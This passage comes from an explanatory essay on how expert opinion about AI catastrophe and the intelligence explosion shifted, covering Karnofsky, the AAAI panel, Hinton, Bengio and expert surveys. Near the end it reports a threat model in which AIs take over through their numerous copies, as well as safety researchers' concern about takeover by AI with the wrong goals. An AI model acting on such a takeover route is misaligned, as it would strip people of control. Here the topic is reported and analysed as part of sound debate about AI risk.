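Experts' silence about an argument is also much weaker evidence against it if they haven't studied it. Suppose someone thinks an argument is as likely to be sound as unsound, then finds that no expert endorses it. If the experts have studied it, he might expect that result only 10% of the time for a sound argument and 95% of the time for an unsound one. He should then lower the chance that it is sound from 50% to about 10%. If the experts have never looked at it, he might expect no endorsements 90% of the time for a sound argument and 95% of the time for an unsound one, so the chance should fall only to about 49%.

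How much weight the experts' opinion deserves therefore depends on whether they had examined the argument. The AAAI subgroup reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so its scepticism deserves some weight, even though the report omits the reasoning. Other researchers were more casual. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) wrote that he was "not remotely worried" and that months of work on an AI algorithm had informed his view. He then responded to one point in a newspaper article instead of explaining why. Months of such work may well teach someone how hard AI is to build, which bears on the date in premise 1, but they teach him little about what a machine far more capable than his own would do.

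Dafoe and Russell warned against trusting eminent sceptics. In September 1933 the physicist Lord Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But they chose this example because Rutherford was wrong, and eminent scientists have also rightly dismissed a great many ideas.

### Essays with their critics' replies

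The book *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, did more than the polls to make the two sides read each other. It includes at least one reply to 17 of the 19 essays that follow the overview.

People from the institute wrote both chapters and replies. Hanson answered Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter on the intelligence explosion, and the philosopher Colin Allen answered Yudkowsky's on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered an essay that predicted a slowdown, and Anissimov answered the Bringsjords' charge that belief in the singularity is a matter of faith. The AAAI panel's report appears in the part headed "Skepticism", still in its interim version three years after the panel met. One of the two comments on it, in Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, argued that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, since more and more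 people would work on it anyway, mostly for happy reasons.

The replies were short. Hanson had at most two pages to answer a chapter of about 26, and no author got to respond to a reply. Still, the book weakens the complaint that the institute published only on its own sites. An academic publisher had printed its case together with objections to it, and sceptics no longer had to search through blog posts to learn what the institute claimed.

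### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky had reasoned about silence in the same way, though without numbers. In 2012 he believed that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of experts has mastered it. The institute didn't seem to be that community, so he guessed that the real experts had strong arguments against it and weren't bothering to state them. His best guess was that their arguments would resemble his own about tools and agents.

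He tested this guess after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and that they didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. He began a more formal investigation in January 2014, and by June he suspected that researchers were inactive even though action might be useful.

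Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out. He thought its message was much the same as the institute's, only clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and no AI researcher he came across used the argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, who therefore can't have had answers ready. A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

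He also learned that in reinforcement learning it may be easier to build an agent than a tool, and that deep learning had made it very hard to see why a system does what it does. He had known both were possible but had thought them unlikely.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He now gives less weight to the absence of expert endorsements and more to simple arguments with surprising conclusions and no clear flaws. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, the large grant-making organisation he then helped to run.

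Karnofsky's account is unusually useful because he explained what he had expected to find and then reported that he hadn't found it. But much of his evidence was informal. He relied heavily on friends, and friends of someone interested in AI risk may not be typical. The new rule also has a drawback, since many simple arguments with surprising conclusions turn out to have flaws that nobody noticed at first. He wrote that he still sympathised with people who held his old views.

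He now has a stake in the subject. Clearer Thinking describes him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the company. These ties are a reason to check what he says about Anthropic, but they can't explain why he changed his mind, because the company didn't exist until 2021.

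### Others who moved, and some who didn't

By about 2014, Selman, the panel's co-chair, saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers". He recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that five years earlier the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He attributed the change mainly to machines beginning to see and hear, after more than fifty years of attempts. He added that researchers hadn't predicted the success of neural networks, which many had abandoned. That missed prediction makes the panel's reassurance about gradual progress look weaker.

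Selman still listed common sense among the unknowns. His example was working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Current language models answer such questions easily.

Douglas Hofstadter, who studies how minds make analogies, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that he doubted the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. In 2023 he said in an interview that the progress of AI terrified him and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind.

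The three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks have since divided. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he no longer thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Yoshua Bengio began to warn of catastrophe the same year, and in September 2026 he and Hinton warned of an intelligence explosion in a joint paper. Yann LeCun still considers large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

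Anyone who discounted the experts' doubts in 2010 should be careful about how much weight they give to the experts' fears now. Hinton and Bengio know as much as anybody about how neural networks learn, so their change of view is good evidence on premise 1 and fairly good evidence on premise 2. Their expertise covers much less of premise 4, which also depends on politics, security and how institutions behave. But unlike many of the earlier sceptics, they have studied the question and given reasons.

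### Danger without the premises

A researcher can think AI is dangerous and still reject most of what the institute said. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, but the dangers he worries about don't depend on superintelligence. He remains one of the best-known critics of the claim that such models are close to AGI.

Karnofsky's present view also differs from the institute's. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) introduces his argument that AIs could take over through the number of their copies, even if they are no smarter than people. Muehlhauser had also described this route. On this argument, a catastrophe doesn't require the superhuman intelligence of premise 1.

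In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. That is far from both Hayes's zero and MIRI's present near-certainty. About two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. In a more recent safety survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many were unfamiliar with specific concepts in AI safety, so they can't all have reached that view by accepting the institute's argument. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This split resembles the 2012 dispute between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky.

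In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. These dates bear only on premise 1, and treating them as a judgment about doom or safety would repeat Etzioni's mistake.

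Even AI safety specialists don't all accept the field's usual views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 of them. Many held that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewers found more opposition to the usual views than they had expected.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could be catastrophic, but he now also supports the old objection. In an essay of early 2026, which TheZvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticises "doomerism" and complains of voices that used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme actions without enough evidence to justify them. TheZvi replies that Amodei is trying to distance himself from people who get the same insults he does.
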